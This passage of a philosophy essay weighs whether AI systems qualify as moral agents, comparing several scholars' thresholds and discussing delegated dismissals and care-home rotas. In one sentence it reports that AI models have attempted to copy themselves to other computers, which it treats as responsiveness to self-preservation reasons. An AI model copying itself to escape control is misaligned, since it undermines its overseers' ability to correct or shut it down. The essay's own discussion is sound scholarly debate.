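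The objection does not depend on whether AI systems are conscious. Semler points out that a woman can believe Switzerland is a country, and take her passport when she travels to Zurich, without any feeling accompanying the belief. But if AI systems also lack beliefs in this ordinary sense, they do not qualify even for deontic agency, the lower of the two statuses, because it requires intentional action.

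Gudmunsen thinks that many artificial systems already have the mental states they need. On this view, a company can have an intention if something in its organisation plays the right role and others can interpret it as an intention, and the same should be true of machines. Sekatskaya also defines mental states by the role they play, and cites 2026 research by Gurnee and colleagues, who found an internal workspace that Anthropic's Claude models use to solve problems in several steps before producing any text.

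Forgetting does not seem to be a serious obstacle to responding to moral reasons. A man who remembers nothing from one day to the next can still intend to make a cup of tea, and he can do wrong by taking someone else's. Inconsistency matters more. If the rota model leaves Ana off a shift for her child's sake but would assign her to it if the wording changed, saying that the model believes her child needs her does not help much.

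But this problem gets smaller as precision improves. A model that scored high on precision would respond consistently to the same facts, and we could predict its behavior by attributing beliefs to it. It would therefore meet much of what interpretivists require, though representationalists would still want to examine its internal workings.

### Verdicts on present systems

Published verdicts on AI systems differ partly because they assume different thresholds.

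| Work | Verdict on present systems | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Gudmunsen | Not yet moral agents | Responsiveness like that of typical humans, together with autonomy |
| Semler | Minimal moral competence, and no moral agency of either kind | Intentional action and moral concepts, and for responsible agency also robust responsiveness and moral understanding |
| Lazar | Strong at recognising reasons, with conduct less studied | Reasonable, well-reasoned and coherent responses |
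| Sekatskaya | "Emergent agents", but not yet full agents | Weak responsiveness and four other conditions |

Semler's thesis, completed in January 2025, relied on evidence from GPT-4, OpenAI's o1 and older models. Its finding that AI systems have only a rudimentary sensitivity to moral features now looks like an underestimate for the best models, at least when the facts are given in writing. Lazar's more favourable 2026 assessment rests on newer models and on tests designed to examine moral reasoning. But Lazar's standard is competence, which a system could meet without being a moral agent. Better scores also do not affect much of Semler's case, because they do not show that a model has intentions or sees moral reasons as moral.

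Sekatskaya requires only weak responsiveness, a standard Fischer and Ravizza thought too low for responsibility. As evidence that current models are responsive to some degree, Sekatskaya points out that companies train them to be helpful, honest and harmless, and that these aims often conflict. For example, someone whose friend has written a mediocre novel cannot be both perfectly honest and perfectly helpful about it, and no fixed rule will produce the right compromise. Sekatskaya infers that a system able to respond to other people's reasons could presumably respond to its own.

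This inference does not establish responsiveness to moral reasons. A manager who is good at predicting what will make Chloe complain responds to facts about what Chloe wants, but the manager may care only about avoiding trouble. Sekatskaya also cites models' attempts to copy themselves to other computers, but these would show at most that the models respond to reasons of self-preservation. The killer who would spare his victim only because of a particular pipe is also weakly responsive to reasons.

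Sekatskaya treats weak responsiveness as one of five conditions for being a free agent of any kind. The others are a drive to keep operating, the capacity to start actions unprompted, psychological continuity over time and a stable personality. Whether an agent meets these conditions is a different question from whether it is responsive enough to be open to moral blame.

### What adequacy would change for delegation and blame

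In Semler's main example about delegation, a corporate executive named Camilla has to dismiss one of two employees. One is the right choice, but working out which would take time. Camilla may flip a coin, ask her assistant manager or use an AI system. The coin is unreliable. Semler stipulates that the assistant and the AI system would both choose correctly and give good reasons, but argues that using the AI system would still be wrong, because its choice would be mere behaviour, like the movement of the wind, whereas the assistant's would be a moral action.

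This matters to Fabiana, the employee who loses her job, because something that is not a moral agent can harm her but cannot wrong her. If a passer-by pushes a man over, the man can demand an apology, compensation and an acknowledgement that he did not deserve it, but he can demand nothing of the wind if it blows him over. Fabiana would have a complaint about the decision if the assistant dismissed her unfairly, but according to Semler, she has no such complaint if an AI system made it.

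Fabiana's right to a fair decision means little if nobody is in a position to respect or violate it. Semler likens a preference for being harmed but not wronged to avoiding broken promises by never making any, which would also deprive people of the good of having promises kept.

One could also say that Camilla wrongs Fabiana by handing over the decision. Semler replies that Fabiana's complaint would then be about the use of an AI system, whereas she objects that the wrong person lost her job. But an AI system's choice does not dismiss anyone until somebody acts on it. Semler allows that delegating may just mean committing oneself to follow the result. In that case Camilla dismisses Fabiana, who can complain that this was unfair of Camilla. The argument is stronger when no person acts after the system, as when an AI agent sends out the rota itself.

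Semler adds that people who delegate too much also lose something. If accurate machines made nearly all moral decisions, people would get little practice in making them and would have less to do with one another as members of a moral community. But Semler accepts that delegation may be acceptable if little is at stake for those affected, if people still make the important and difficult decisions, or if the person affected agrees to it. On this view, the care home could let a model arrange routine swaps between willing colleagues, but not decide whom to dismiss.

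If an AI system became a responsible moral agent, Fabiana could have a complaint against the system itself, and we could blame it for an unfair choice. If it reached only the lower status, it could wrong her without anyone being responsible for that wrong. In either case, the company would still have to answer for using the system. We should be wary when a company announces that its model is a moral agent shortly after the model has done something terrible.

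### Roles for agents without feelings

Semler argues that even a fully responsible AI system would be unsuited to some roles if it were not conscious. Unlike human moral agents, it would not feel guilt, sympathy or regret, although it could recognise that these were appropriate and act accordingly. If, as Semler assumes, only conscious beings have moral status, we also could not wrong the system, even though it could wrong us.

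These differences hardly matter for a mechanic deciding whether to let a customer jump the queue because her cat is ill. The customer needs someone to consider her request fairly and be responsible for the answer. The differences matter more for a military commander who may send a soldier to her death, because the soldier can expect her commander to share in the trust that holds the unit together and to feel the weight of the decision. They also matter for jurors, who should be the defendant's peers. A non-conscious juror could never be in the defendant's position, because it could not feel blame. How much the differences matter for doctors may depend on whether the patient has come for a single screening or for years of treatment.

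AI systems can be compared to companies, which many philosophers think can be moral agents even though a company itself feels nothing. Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess argue that a company can have a working equivalent of guilt. It can accept responsibility, focus on its failures, compensate its victims and change its ways. Semler agrees that this is often enough, but thinks that we sometimes also want somebody to feel bad, for example after an oil spill. Some of a company's members can feel bad about what it did, but an AI system with no consciousness contains nobody who could.

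Semler also concludes that if non-conscious agents have no welfare or rights, we may punish them in whatever way gets the best results, even for wrongs they did not commit. This depends on two disputed assumptions, that the system feels nothing and that a being without feelings has no moral status. Semler acknowledges that some philosophers reject the second. Nobody can reliably tell whether an AI system is conscious, so it would be reckless to punish one this way on a guess that it feels nothing.

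We can keep AI systems out of some jobs in the care home without being so certain. Even if a model drew up the rota as well as any manager, a dying resident might want somebody at her bedside who will miss her.
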